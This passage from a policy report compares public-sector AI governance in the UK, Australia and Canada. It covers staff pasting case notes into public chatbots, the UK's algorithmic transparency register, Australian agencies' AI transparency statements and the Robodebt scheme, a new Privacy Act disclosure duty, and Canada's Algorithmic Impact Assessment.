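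One participant said of the council's traffic to ChatGPT that "the increase is significantly over a thousand users a month". The remark most likely describes growth, but the published quotation doesn't include the council's size or the starting level. It also doesn't show what users typed, and some may have been doing routine work such as rewording a notice about bin collections. Visiting ChatGPT isn't necessarily shadow use, because most councils allow it in some form. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2025 consultation by the Local Government Association, which represents councils, in which only 3% of responding councils had completely banned generative AI tools on their devices.

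The evidence about case notes is more worrying but second-hand. The paper quotes people describing what other staff do, and none of them admits to doing it. Its most specific report, of practitioners pasting in sensitive data about children, comes from a participant who had designed an AI drafting tool. That participant may well have seen the practice, but may also have an interest in concluding that staff need better tools.

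The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and then through those people's contacts, which is a sensible way to reach experts. Lyu and colleagues themselves call the findings illustrative rather than representative. The study gives good reason to think that shadow use with personal data happens in some councils, but it can't show whether the practice is common or rare among social workers. The interviews ended four months before the new ethics framework came out, so they are evidence only about the Playbook and its predecessors.

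Two percentages in the paper also need care. Its literature review states that fewer than 1% of UK public-sector organisations have fully put responsible AI into operation. Lyu and colleagues take this figure from a survey of the responsible AI field and an article on organisational capabilities, not from their interviews, and they don't explain who counted the organisations or what "fully" meant, so it can't be used to measure UK practice. The paper also says that 95% of councils are using or exploring generative AI, which is a Local Government Association figure, and later that 95% of local staff use AI. The second claim looks like a misstatement of the first. The difference is large, because a council with a single pilot project counts as "exploring".

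### Why staff might ignore the rule

Participants stressed most that staff use public chatbots because councils are slow to offer a safe alternative. They did not describe staff as indifferent to privacy. A practitioner with a long assessment to summarise and no approved tool can open a free one in seconds. On this account, a cautious council may increase the risk, because staff continue to use public chatbots while it decides. Several participants called inertia the biggest risk.

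Participants also often complained about training. One described their organisation's policy on responsible AI as long-winded, full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Others said that staff taught themselves or copied colleagues. National guidance can't do much if staff don't read their organisation's policy, and the full ethics framework, with its seven principles and dozens of recommended actions, is a lot for a social worker to read between visits.

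Both problems stem from a shortage of money and skilled people. One participant cited a government review which found that only 2% of local public-sector staff have a background in digital, data or technology, compared with 6% across the whole public sector. Participants regarded DPIAs as one of the main defences against misuse, but said that councils vary greatly in their capacity to do them well. Managers also write DPIAs for systems they plan to introduce, so the assessments are poorly suited to preventing shadow use, such as a colleague pasting notes into a public chatbot.

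Participants also blamed dependence on suppliers. They described a small market in which specialist firms add their own AI to existing products, charge extra for it and respond slowly to requests. This could explain why approved tools are late or unsuitable. It is a less convincing explanation for why staff paste text into public chatbots, since some would still prefer the chatbot they use at home even if their council had excellent suppliers.

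An approved tool would do more to solve the confidentiality problem than the accuracy problem. One participant told Lyu and colleagues about a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary's content was completely different. If the social worker had not read it, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan.

The UK's rule against entering unpublished information is very clear. If these explanations are right, staff break it because they haven't seen it, or because following it would take an evening's work and breaking it seems to have no consequences. One participant said that having an AI policy "doesn't necessarily change what they do in practice".

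### The government's answer and the calls for a law

The government has mostly responded to such problems with clearer guidance. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service opened an online AI Knowledge Hub, which gathers its advice, tools and examples. It also planned an advisory panel on responsible AI, an interactive version of the ethics framework and new advice on buying AI, all for March or April 2026. The interactive framework could help with the complaint that policies are unreadable, and better buying advice might strengthen councils' position with suppliers. None of these measures gives councils an approved chatbot or the money to run one.

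Open Rights Group wants legislation instead. On 3 September 2026, in Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026), it urged the minister for AI to regulate public-sector systems in line with human rights, with support from a Labour, a Liberal Democrat and a Green MP. The call accompanied a policy paper. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, makes eight proposals, which include:

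- an impact assessment before any system goes into use
- permission for specified uses only, with a new application for any other use
- expiry dates for systems that pose a high risk to human rights
- regular audits and compulsory reporting of incidents
- publicly developed open-source alternatives to commercial systems
- an independent regulator with enforcement powers, accountable to Parliament

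The case for a law rests partly on the claim that there are no "effective and coherent mandatory rules" at present. That claim depends heavily on the words "effective" and "coherent", because the DPIA is mandatory and the legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned six months earlier describes "a rich tapestry of controls" in existing law. Both positions can be right if the problem is that nobody enforces the controls consistently. In that case, a regulator with staff and powers would matter more than another set of duties.

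It is doubtful that the proposals would reach much shadow use. Permission for specified uses works when an organisation knowingly introduces a system, but not when a social worker opens a public chatbot without asking anyone. Putting a child's case notes into one probably already breaches data protection law, so a new ban would add little. Compulsory incident reporting could help more by starting to show how often this happens, if staff were willing to report themselves. Publicly owned alternatives would address the reason interviewees stressed most, but would take years and a lot of money to build.

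Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for action. On 14 September 2026, its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The government's reply was due by 14 November. It had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

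## United Kingdom: the public register of algorithmic tools

Most of the UK's ethics guidance on AI is voluntary, but the government has made one part compulsory. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a public body describes an algorithmic tool on a standard form, and the government publishes the completed form, called a record, on its website. Together the records form a public register of the algorithmic tools that government bodies use. Publishing records was voluntary when the standard came out in November 2021. In February 2024 the government announced that it would become compulsory for central government, so one can compare the same commitment before and after it became binding policy.

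The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, found in February 2020 that public bodies were not open enough about their use of AI, according to its later progress report, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*. Outsiders had learned most of what they knew from freedom of information requests and "indecipherable" procurement data. The Committee recommended guidelines on how public bodies should disclose their AI systems. When it asked about progress in July 2023, the government presented the ATRS as its answer. The Committee reported this reply without judging whether the standard was good enough.

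### Which tools need a record

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to all departments and to the arm's-length bodies that deal with the public, such as the prison and probation service. These organisations must publish a record for any tool, in use or on trial, that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. The tool need not use AI. The invented fraud model would need a record because it scores claims, even though staff carry out the investigations. A model that only forecasts demand for a service normally wouldn't need one, so the council's forecast of special educational needs wouldn't either, even if the policy covered councils.

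Councils are free to ignore the standard, which the government only recommends to them. Police forces are too, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology confirmed in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. At that point the register held two police records.

The policy gives examples of tools that need no record, and two of them matter for privacy. The first is software that compares several data sources to work out which records belong to the same person, for instance to clean up a database. Such matching can involve a lot of personal data, and a wrong match could attach one claimant's earnings to another's file. The second is a chatbot, such as Microsoft Copilot, that staff use on their own initiative to summarise meetings, so the register does not help to find this kind of unofficial use.

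### From six records to 125

Very few bodies published records voluntarily. The team behind the standard tested it with public bodies in 2022 and had published six records from these pilots when it described the project to OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. The total was therefore still about six in May 2024, three months after the government had announced the requirement.

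After the announcement, officials still had to settle the scope, exemptions and timetable in March 2024, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard getting ready for adoption at scale* (2024). The government published the scope and exemptions policy on 17 December 2024, naming 17 departments that had to comply first. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported that almost 30 records appeared in about two months.

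The timing suggests that the duty had little effect until departments knew which bodies and tools it covered. That fits the complaint that declarative texts fail because they don't specify who must do what. But some departments may have had records ready and waited for the exemptions policy to release them. Departments were also under pressure from Parliament. The Public Accounts Committee questioned senior officials about government AI on 30 January 2025 (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2025). And the Government Digital Service's additions in May 2025 included 10 records from councils and devolved administrations, which the duty did not cover. The duty probably explains most, but not all, of the increase.

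The official figures don't always agree. In November 2025, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*) put the total at "over 36", well below the 59 counted six months earlier. The figure may date from the Government Digital Service's announcement in May, which mentioned 26 recent records from central government alongside those 10, or 36 in total.

*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the register held 125 records by April 2026. According to the article, the government also kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March 2025.

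### What "every tool" leaves out

The promise covered departments but not their associated public bodies, many of which run the services that people use. Some of these bodies have published records anyway. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, for example, published one for a tool that helps it choose which vehicle-testing garages to inspect. The promise also left out tools that departments introduced or discovered after March 2025.

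The word "identified" also matters, because each department draws up its own list of tools and outsiders have no complete list to compare it with. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, told Parliament that there is no single compulsory reporting mechanism that counts every AI tool in use across government. But when asked separately that month whether the department kept a register of government AI systems, Murray pointed to the ATRS.

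The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, published in March 2024, provides the closest thing to an independent count of government AI uses. Government bodies that answered its survey reported 74 uses already in operation, when the register held about six records. The gap was large, but it doesn't give a rate of compliance because some of the 74 would not have needed a record. The register has since passed 74 records, although departments have also been adding tools and the register includes some that aren't AI.

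In June 2026 the search page of the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* listed 37 organisations, including nine of the UK's several hundred councils and still only two police bodies. The culture department was missing, although it was one of the 17 departments required to comply first. It may have no tools in scope, but the policy doesn't require departments to declare this, so readers can't tell whether a missing department has nothing to report or has failed to report.

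The penalty for not publishing is also weaker than it first appears. Murray told Parliament that the requirement is a policy rather than a law, and that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives funds for a tool in scope. But the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), the guidance for teams seeking approval for spending, requires only teams with certain requests, such as those rated high for risk and importance, to explain how they will comply. Answering "no" "will not lead to an automatic rejection". A team that builds a tool with existing staff and money might never be asked.

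### What a record contains

The first tier of the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), last updated in May 2025, is a plain summary for the general public. The second tier has eight more detailed sheets for readers such as journalists and researchers. These cover who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into a decision, how people can appeal, how it works and what could go wrong. The Netherlands also has a national register of algorithms, while Australia asks each agency for a statement about its use of AI in general.

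Several fields deal with personal data. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance on filling in the form, asks for:

- sensitive attributes, including details that could stand in for them, such as a birthplace that hints at race
- the quantity of data, as a check on whether it is proportionate to the task
- who can access the data, including suppliers, and how the body stores it
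- any data sharing agreements
- impact assessments such as the DPIA, as either a link or a summary

Writing a record is a modest burden, taking most teams three to five hours once they have gathered the information. But a body can comply by summarising its data protection impact assessment instead of publishing it.

### The Warm Homes record

The energy department (DESNZ) published its *Warm Homes* record on 30 March 2026. It is a good example because the tool is simple and the record is fairly full. Low-income households use the tool to check whether they might qualify for a grant to improve their home's energy efficiency. They enter details such as their address and income band, and the software applies fixed rules, with no machine learning. If they appear eligible, it passes their contact details to the local council. People submit about 2,000 requests a month.

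The register entry says that DESNZ collects 13 main types of data for each referral and stores them on UK servers. Council staff need two forms of identification to log in and can see only referrals to their own council. The supplier, Softwire, has limited access for building and maintaining the service. DESNZ also admits that the tool will wrongly turn away some eligible people, because it leaves out some routes to eligibility to keep the questionnaire short. Those people can contact their council, but DESNZ expects that some won't and may miss out on the grant.

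Other answers are harder to interpret. DESNZ says in one field that it keeps the data for the duration of the grant, and in another that it keeps the data for up to two years after the funding ends. It lists as a benefit that new council staff get immediate access to all their council's earlier referrals, but doesn't explain why they would need them. It reports a completed DPIA in one place but only a completed "DPIA screening" in another. A screening is normally the preliminary check on whether a full assessment is necessary. Both statements could be true, but the record has no link to the DPIA that would confirm this. The short summary is entirely favourable and mentions no changes resulting from the assessment.

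The record mentions data sharing agreements with councils and another department, but it doesn't give their terms or mention the Department for Work and Pensions. A separate UK government register, which covers data sharing under the Digital Economy Act, includes an agreement to send that department the names, addresses and dates of birth of applicants for the same grant. The department checks whether they receive qualifying benefits and sends back a yes or no. The eligibility checker doesn't appear to collect dates of birth, so this check probably happens later in the application. If so, the record is accurate about the tool, but applicants still have to find both registers to learn where their data goes.

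The date of the record is also a problem, because the duty to publish applies from the pilot stage. DESNZ was aiming to launch the tool on 1 April 2025. If it launched on time, people used it for nearly a year before the record was published.

### Exemptions for security and law enforcement

A department can withhold sensitive details from a record. Under the exemptions policy, it should publish what it would release if someone made a freedom of information request for the complete version, and remove or blur the rest. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it should publish nothing. The government expects this to be rare.

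For most tools the policy recommends giving less detail, such as the general type of data instead of the exact sources. Valid reasons include national security and the risk that people will "game" a tool by learning how to avoid detection. However, the guidance casts doubt on secrecy as a form of security. If publishing the ordinary details of a tool would make it easier to attack, the tool very likely has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. Departments should also avoid using commercial confidentiality too broadly, and should warn suppliers about the records before they bid.

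Law enforcement has no blanket exemption. The policy's examples of tools that need a record include one that scores the risk of harm associated with a detainee and one that helps customs officers choose what to search. But the department that runs the tool decides how much to reveal. Someone whose freedom of information request is refused can complain to the ICO. The ATRS policy sets out no equivalent route for a reader who thinks a record leaves out too much, so that reader would first have to make a freedom of information request.

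Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes the campaign group's attempt to learn about a Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases. The Home Office, quoted by the ICO, says the tool applies rules to recommend the next immigration action to consider. Privacy International spent a year making requests and complained to the ICO before the Home Office disclosed some information. The Home Office still withheld specifics, arguing that migrants could use them to game the system. That is also one of the reasons that would justify a less detailed ATRS record.

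Privacy International concluded from documents it obtained that caseworkers had to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. This account comes from a group that has filed a formal complaint against the Home Office, but it illustrates a limit of the register. In a press release about a batch of records, UK ministers stressed that the records show how trained staff still make the final decision. That could be true of a tool even if its design pushes staff towards accepting its recommendations.

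The law also gives less protection when a person makes the final decision. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since February 2026 people have had specific rights to contest significant decisions based solely on automated processing and to have a human intervene. These rights don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if a tool's recommendation strongly influenced the outcome. People affected by these decisions still have their general data protection rights, but they need to know that a tool was involved, which they could learn from a detailed record.

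### Whether the records make a difference

The government wanted the records to improve public understanding and trust, but the number of records measures neither. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service planned to assess over the following year whether the records were achieving their original aims. The science department also asked CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that works on AI policy, to review the standard, and was still considering the recommendations in spring 2026. Despite the register's growth, Open Rights Group still called the government's adoption of AI opaque in its September 2026 report on public sector AI.

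The register may have had more effect inside government. Departments had to search for their own tools and name someone to coordinate the records, which changed their procedures. The guidance also suggests that filling in the form helps a team think through a tool's risks. An evaluator could test this by asking whether completing a record had led any team to remove a data field or shorten a retention period.

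## Australia: compulsory transparency statements and what they disclose

Australia, like the UK, turned a voluntary promise of openness into binding policy. Each Australian agency publishes one statement about all its AI, whereas the UK register has a record for each tool. Several groups of researchers have read the Australian statements, so there is fairly good evidence of what they contain, but much less evidence of what the agencies do. Robodebt, the country's best-known failure of automated government, would probably not have needed a statement.

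### From the 2019 principles to a binding policy

The federal government published eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles in 2019, including one on privacy protection and security. The Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which took effect on 1 September 2024, introduced binding rules for agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which oversees the federal government's use of technology, administers the policy.

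The policy initially had two main requirements for each agency, which were to name an accountable official to carry it out and to publish an AI transparency statement by the end of February 2025, as iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI* reported. Mallesons' *AI transparency in Government leaderboard*, a law firm's review, found that only 60% of the agencies required to publish a statement did so on time.

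Version 2.0 replaced the first policy on 15 December 2025. The DTA's *Strategy and oversight* sets out most of the duties below:

| Duty | Deadline | Who must receive the result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency statement | February 2025, then yearly updates | The public |
| Accountable official | Already in force | The DTA |
| Strategic position on adopting AI | June 2026 | The agency's staff |
| Named owner for each use of AI in scope | December 2026 | The accountable official |
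| Register of those uses | December 2026 | The DTA, every six months |
| Impact assessment of those uses | New uses first, existing ones over time | Nobody outside the agency, as a rule |

Agencies must also set up ways for staff and the public to report concerns about AI, and a process for handling incidents. The new duties require much more than publishing a web page, but the public sees little of the result. Agencies don't have to publish the register, which is the closest Australian equivalent of the UK's.

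### Privacy, security and public chatbots

On privacy, data governance and cyber security, the DTA mostly refers agencies to existing laws and frameworks. The DTA's *Implementation* (2025) explains that the policy should complement these and not duplicate them. That is reasonable, since a second set of privacy rules could conflict with the Privacy Act. Agencies consider these subjects together in the impact assessment. The National Indigenous Australians Agency, for example, plans to use it to identify privacy, security and cultural safety risks, according to its statement in the APS AI Tracker, an archive at the Australian National University.

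The transparency statement is less useful on privacy. An agency must cover its reasons for using AI, the kinds of use, any use that affects the public without human review, its monitoring, its compliance with the policy and the law, and the date of the last update. It doesn't have to list the personal data its AI uses or the bodies that supplied the data. If the invented benefits agency from earlier were Australian, it could publish a complete statement that included a sentence about complying with the Privacy Act but didn't mention the tax records.

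Separate interim guidance covers public chatbots. The DTA's *Data and digital* describes it as helping staff make responsible choices about when and how to use them. Agencies differ widely in which tools they allow. When researchers read the statements in 2025, the finance department let staff use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as internal tools, while the trade commission approved only Microsoft's Copilot. Permission to use a public chatbot isn't permission to paste in personal data, but a reader of the finance department's statement would want to know what information staff could enter.

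Some agencies have since been more explicit. The prime minister's department added a rule in September 2026 against staff putting personal, sensitive or classified information into AI tools, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*. The tribunal that reviews government decisions banned public AI tools in June, according to the tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal*.

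A transparency statement can't establish whether staff obey the rules. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reported that parliament's audit committee recommended adding detailed questions about AI to the annual survey of public servants. If the survey asked about unapproved tools, and staff answered honestly, it would measure shadow use far better than the 17 British interviews.

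### Exempt bodies and the lack of a penalty

The policy excludes the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, which includes the intelligence work of the federal police and the home affairs department. These bodies may adopt parts of the policy where that wouldn't compromise national security. The policy covers the rest of the federal police's work, but the police withhold detailed examples of their AI use to protect sensitive capabilities, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police*.

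The policy also only "encourages" corporate Commonwealth entities, which are public bodies legally separate from the Commonwealth, to take part. Some of them make decisions that greatly affect individuals, including the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme that funds support for disabled people. Information Age reported that the agency had published no statement, although it was seeking technology to "accurately predict support needs". For people who depend on that support, this gap may matter more than the gap for intelligence agencies.

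Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) point out in *AI Transparency in Practice* that neither the policy nor the standard for transparency statements sets a consequence for an agency that ignores the policy. They add that Australian courts have traditionally been reluctant to grant a remedy for breach of a policy.

The government has also dropped plans for stronger measures. In 2025 it abandoned a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails on AI, and it later scrapped a promised AI advisory body after spending almost A$200,000 to find experts for it, according to Johnson (2026) in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*.

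### How many agencies complied

Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, researchers at the University of Sydney, began looking for the statements in August 2025, six months after the deadline. There was no central list of statements, and they could not find a list of the agencies required to publish them.

The researchers first searched as a technically skilled member of the public might, using code that ran repeated Google searches of government websites. They then took a list of federal bodies from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy and freedom of information, and checked each body's website, first with software and then by hand. The second method was more reliable. With additions from the DTA, they collected 110 statements, some of them voluntary. The DTA recommends linking to the statement from a site's main menu, but very few statements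 were linked that way. Another 30 bodies that the policy might cover appeared to have no statement.

The DTA disagreed. In November 2025 it gave the researchers a list of 92 bodies, and they understood its position to be that the policy bound only these bodies and that all of them had complied.

There are two further counts. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 173 bodies they considered eligible. The APS AI Tracker, which has saved a copy of each statement every day since November 2025, gives its own totals in *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*.

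| Who counted | When | Bodies considered | Statements | Bodies without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | November 2025 | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Weatherall and colleagues | August to November 2025 | 208 | 110 | 30 that the policy might cover |
| Pan and colleagues | November 2025 | 173 | 101 | 72 |
| APS AI Tracker | June 2026 | 126 | 112 | 3, plus 11 exempt |

Most of the disagreement is about which bodies the policy binds. ADM+S, the researchers' own centre, reports in *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) that the DTA considers the 30 bodies out of scope. One of them, the National Disability Insurance Agency, has not published a statement and does not have to. So the 92 bodies on a narrow list could all have complied even though 30 on a wider list have published nothing.

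There is still some reason to doubt the DTA's perfect score. Weatherall and colleagues describe the list they received as one of bodies that had published statements, so it would leave out any body that had failed to publish. The list also included a health agency that closed in 2014, for which the researchers could find neither a statement nor a website, and five parliamentary bodies that they think the policy doesn't cover.

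The list has also changed. By March 2026 the DTA had put links to the statements on one page, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, which was the researchers' first recommendation. The page's compulsory section includes the Net Zero Economy Authority, one of the 30 bodies for which they had found no statement. It also includes the vocational training regulator, which was not on the list of 92. It was evidently less settled which bodies had to publish a statement than a score of 100% implied.

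The DTA adds on the same page that it "does not validate or endorse individual statements". An agency therefore counts as compliant once it has a statement, whatever the statement contains.

### What readers learn from a statement

A member of the Sydney team read all 110 statements. Fourteen agencies said they didn't use AI, and in five cases the reader couldn't tell whether the agency used it. The online safety regulator, for instance, wrote that it "may employ AI" in various functions, which could refer to current or future use.

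Fourteen statements didn't address human oversight, although the standard requires it, and seven of these came from agencies that use AI. Another eight agencies that use AI didn't record appointing an accountable official, though they may have told the DTA privately. These are clear failures, but roughly 90 of the agencies were definitely using AI, so most of them addressed both subjects.

The more common problem was that statements met the standard but told readers very little, which Weatherall and colleagues call "literal compliance". Nineteen statements repeated or closely paraphrased the standard's wording about AI and the public. The Treasury, for example, says that it doesn't use AI in ways that the public may directly interact with, or be significantly affected by, without human intervention. This could mean the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, that the AI affects people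 only slightly, or that it affects them a lot and an official checks the result. A person with a complaint about an automated decision would need to know which of these is true.

The researchers rightly blame the standard for this. It combines three questions in one clause, so an agency can respond to the clause without answering any of them. They recommend asking the questions separately. Some agencies already do more than the standard requires. For example, IP Australia, which registers trade marks, disclosed a fully automated tool that checks them and interacts directly with the public.

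Pan and colleagues found that the median statement has 498 words and requires roughly a college-level reading ability. They also had GPT-5 test whether each statement followed the government's advice on plain language. None passed for simple words, but the test was strict. GPT-5 marked statements down for words such as "assess" and "prepare", and only 6% of other government documents passed the same test. Every statement discussed compliance with rules, typically several times, but only 41% defined AI.

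Many agencies also copied wording from the DTA's model statement, and Swift (2025), in *APS AI Tracker*, found that some had adopted it almost verbatim. By the tracker's measure, none of the wording in the health department's statement was its own. A copied sentence doesn't show that anyone checked whether it was true, but it isn't proof of neglect either, since two agencies that use only Copilot could truthfully publish the same sentence.

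The statements became more informative after version 2.0, at least in some agencies. The social services department named its tools and added a table of the policy's duties, most of them marked "In development" with dates up to December 2026, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. The disability services regulator had said that it used no AI, but in February 2026 it disclosed that it used Copilot and separate software that transcribes calls and analyses callers' mood. It also planned to have a language model label complaints and incident reports, as the APS AI Tracker's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission* shows. An outsider can't tell whether the regulator had started using AI since its earlier statement or had already been using it without disclosing it.

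Updates can also remove commitments. In the same month, the veterans' affairs department disclosed new uses of AI but removed its promises to monitor how staff use the technology and to review the statement every year, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*. The department is in the defence portfolio, which the policy doesn't cover, so the policy didn't prevent this. The tracker uses language models to summarise edits, but it also shows the changed text so readers can check the summaries.

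### Automated decisions that nobody would call AI

Much of the automation that affects people's payments is too simple to count as AI, so agencies can leave it out of their AI transparency statements. One example is a program that calculates a benefit from a formula in an act of parliament. The Attorney-General's Department says most automated decisions in the federal government are of this kind.

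An older law, the Freedom of Information Act 1982, may require agencies to disclose automated decision-making anyway, because they must publish the rules and practices they use to make decisions about the public. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) in January 2026, examined whether agencies do so for automated decisions. It identified 64 statutes that allow computer programs to make decisions, and 23 agencies with such powers. In October 2025, OAIC staff searched those agencies' websites, including their AI statements, for information about automated decisions that a member of the public could reasonably find.

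Four of the 23 agencies disclosed that they automate decisions, but none explained clearly how. Nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made them, and ten didn't mention them. No agency had published a policy on when it would let a computer decide.

Some of the 23 agencies may never have used their power to automate, so four in 23 is not a disclosure rate. The OAIC looked for outside evidence rather than asking the agencies, and found signs of undisclosed automation at two more. One regulator had declared in its AI statement that it didn't use AI to make decisions without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The declaration could still be true, but it would not have told a person paying the fee that the calculation was automated.

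The agencies have a partial excuse, because the OAIC's guidelines on the Freedom of Information Act didn't cover automated decisions. The OAIC has since proposed adding them. The Department of Education replied that any extra administrative burden should be "appropriate and well-targeted".

### Would the policy have stopped Robodebt?

Robodebt, which began in 2015, was a scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the income the tax office had on record. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures typically covered a year. When the two records didn't match and the person couldn't supply old payslips, the scheme spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

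Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their A$26,000 income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. Averaging treated them as earning A$1,000 even in the fortnights when they truthfully reported no income, so they appeared to owe money. A Royal Commission later found that this method didn't comply with the rules for calculating income in social security law.

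This was a failure of data sharing as much as of automation. Tax records that were accurate for their original purpose of assessing a year's tax could still produce the wrong result for a particular fortnight. Encryption and access controls would not have prevented the error.

The present AI policy would probably not have applied to Robodebt, which estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26. The policy uses the OECD's definition of AI, under which a system infers from its input how to produce an output, and simple division is unlikely to meet that definition.

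If Robodebt had counted as AI, version 2.0 would have offered some protection. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research that attributes Robodebt to a missing layer of governance between the policy and its operation, with no register of sources, no channel for raising problems and no published criteria for testing a decision. Version 2.0 has rough equivalents of the register and the channel. An impact assessment might also have led someone to ask whether a yearly total can show what a person earned in one fortnight, and that question would have been enough to reveal the flaw.

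But the agency that wanted to recover the money would have done the assessment itself, and the public would not have seen it. The transparency statement would have helped even less, because the agency could have written that it analysed data to identify overpayments and complied with all applicable laws. Officials went ahead with Robodebt in breach of a statute, so a policy with no penalty probably wouldn't have stopped them.

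The Royal Commission made a more demanding recommendation, that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. People would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their automated decisions in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. An expert who saw Robodebt's averaging rule could have spotted the error quickly. In January 2026 the attorney-general's department was still developing the framework.

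### The privacy law duty from 10 December 2026

One statutory duty is about to begin. From 10 December 2026, under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, agencies and many companies must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Corrs' *Automated decision making preparing for the new transparency obligation* sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.
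2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that the privacy policy must then describe the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds in which they play a substantial part. HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* says the duty isn't limited to AI and can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The duty therefore covers much of what the AI statements leave out. It also applies more widely than the UK's new right to contest automated decisions, which people lose once an official is meaningfully involved. It covers old systems if they make decisions after the start date.

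Robodebt would very likely have met all three conditions. The benefits agency would have had to disclose that computer programs used people's income data in decisions about debts. That might have helped a lawyer or journalist to ask sooner how the debts were calculated, but the agency would not have had to publish the formula, so the statement would not have shown that it averaged a year's income.

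The OAIC published its final guidance on 30 September (*New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026), leaving agencies about ten weeks to prepare. There is no evidence yet of how well they have done so. The duty does have a regulator, the OAIC, which announced its first infringement and compliance notices under new powers on 3 December (OAIC, 2026). Those notices could not concern automated decisions because the duty began a week later.

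## Canada: a compulsory impact assessment that sets the safeguards

The British and Australian rules mostly require agencies to disclose the AI they use. Canada's federal government went further and turned its principles into a score. Before a department automates a decision about someone, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that rates how risky the system is. A higher score brings stricter safeguards, including a rule that a person must make the final decision. Officials don't have to work out which safeguards are "appropriate", but the department that wants the system answers the questions itself.

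Public distrust was one reason for the assessment questionnaire. *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2018), which proposed it, cited a poll in which only 30% of Canadians found it acceptable for algorithms to decide who can access government support. The assessment became compulsory under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government launched on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, oversees how departments are run, and its Secretariat administers the directive.

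The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is binding policy. Its 2023 text lets the Treasury Board respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. However, Mabkhout's *Directive*, a legal analysis in French, uses the Canadian directive as an example of an instrument that guides officials' discretion but lacks true binding legal status.

### Which systems need an assessment

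The directive covers technology that makes an administrative decision about a person or business, or helps an official make one, whether or not the technology counts as AI. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, updated in June 2025, this includes programs that follow fixed rules, summarise an applicant's file or match data from several sources. A department can't avoid the directive by having an official sign off each decision.

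The directive exempts programs that only perform calculations or apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. It probably would have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme because, although the averaging rule was simple arithmetic, the scheme also matched data and replaced an official's inquiries into people's earnings. A department in a hurry could still have claimed the exemption by classifying the scheme as a calculation.

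About 97 federal institutions must follow the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, does not have to, because its own statute excludes it. If the invented benefits agency were a Canadian department, it would need an assessment for its fraud model, but the tax agency that supplied the records would not need one for its own fraud models. The directive also excludes the armed forces and national security systems, although the Secretariat encourages departments to apply as many of the rules to those systems as they safely can.

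Experiments are exempt until the results affect real people, so a small pilot needs an assessment if it contributes to decisions about claimants. A department that can't meet a requirement can ask a central review board for an exception.

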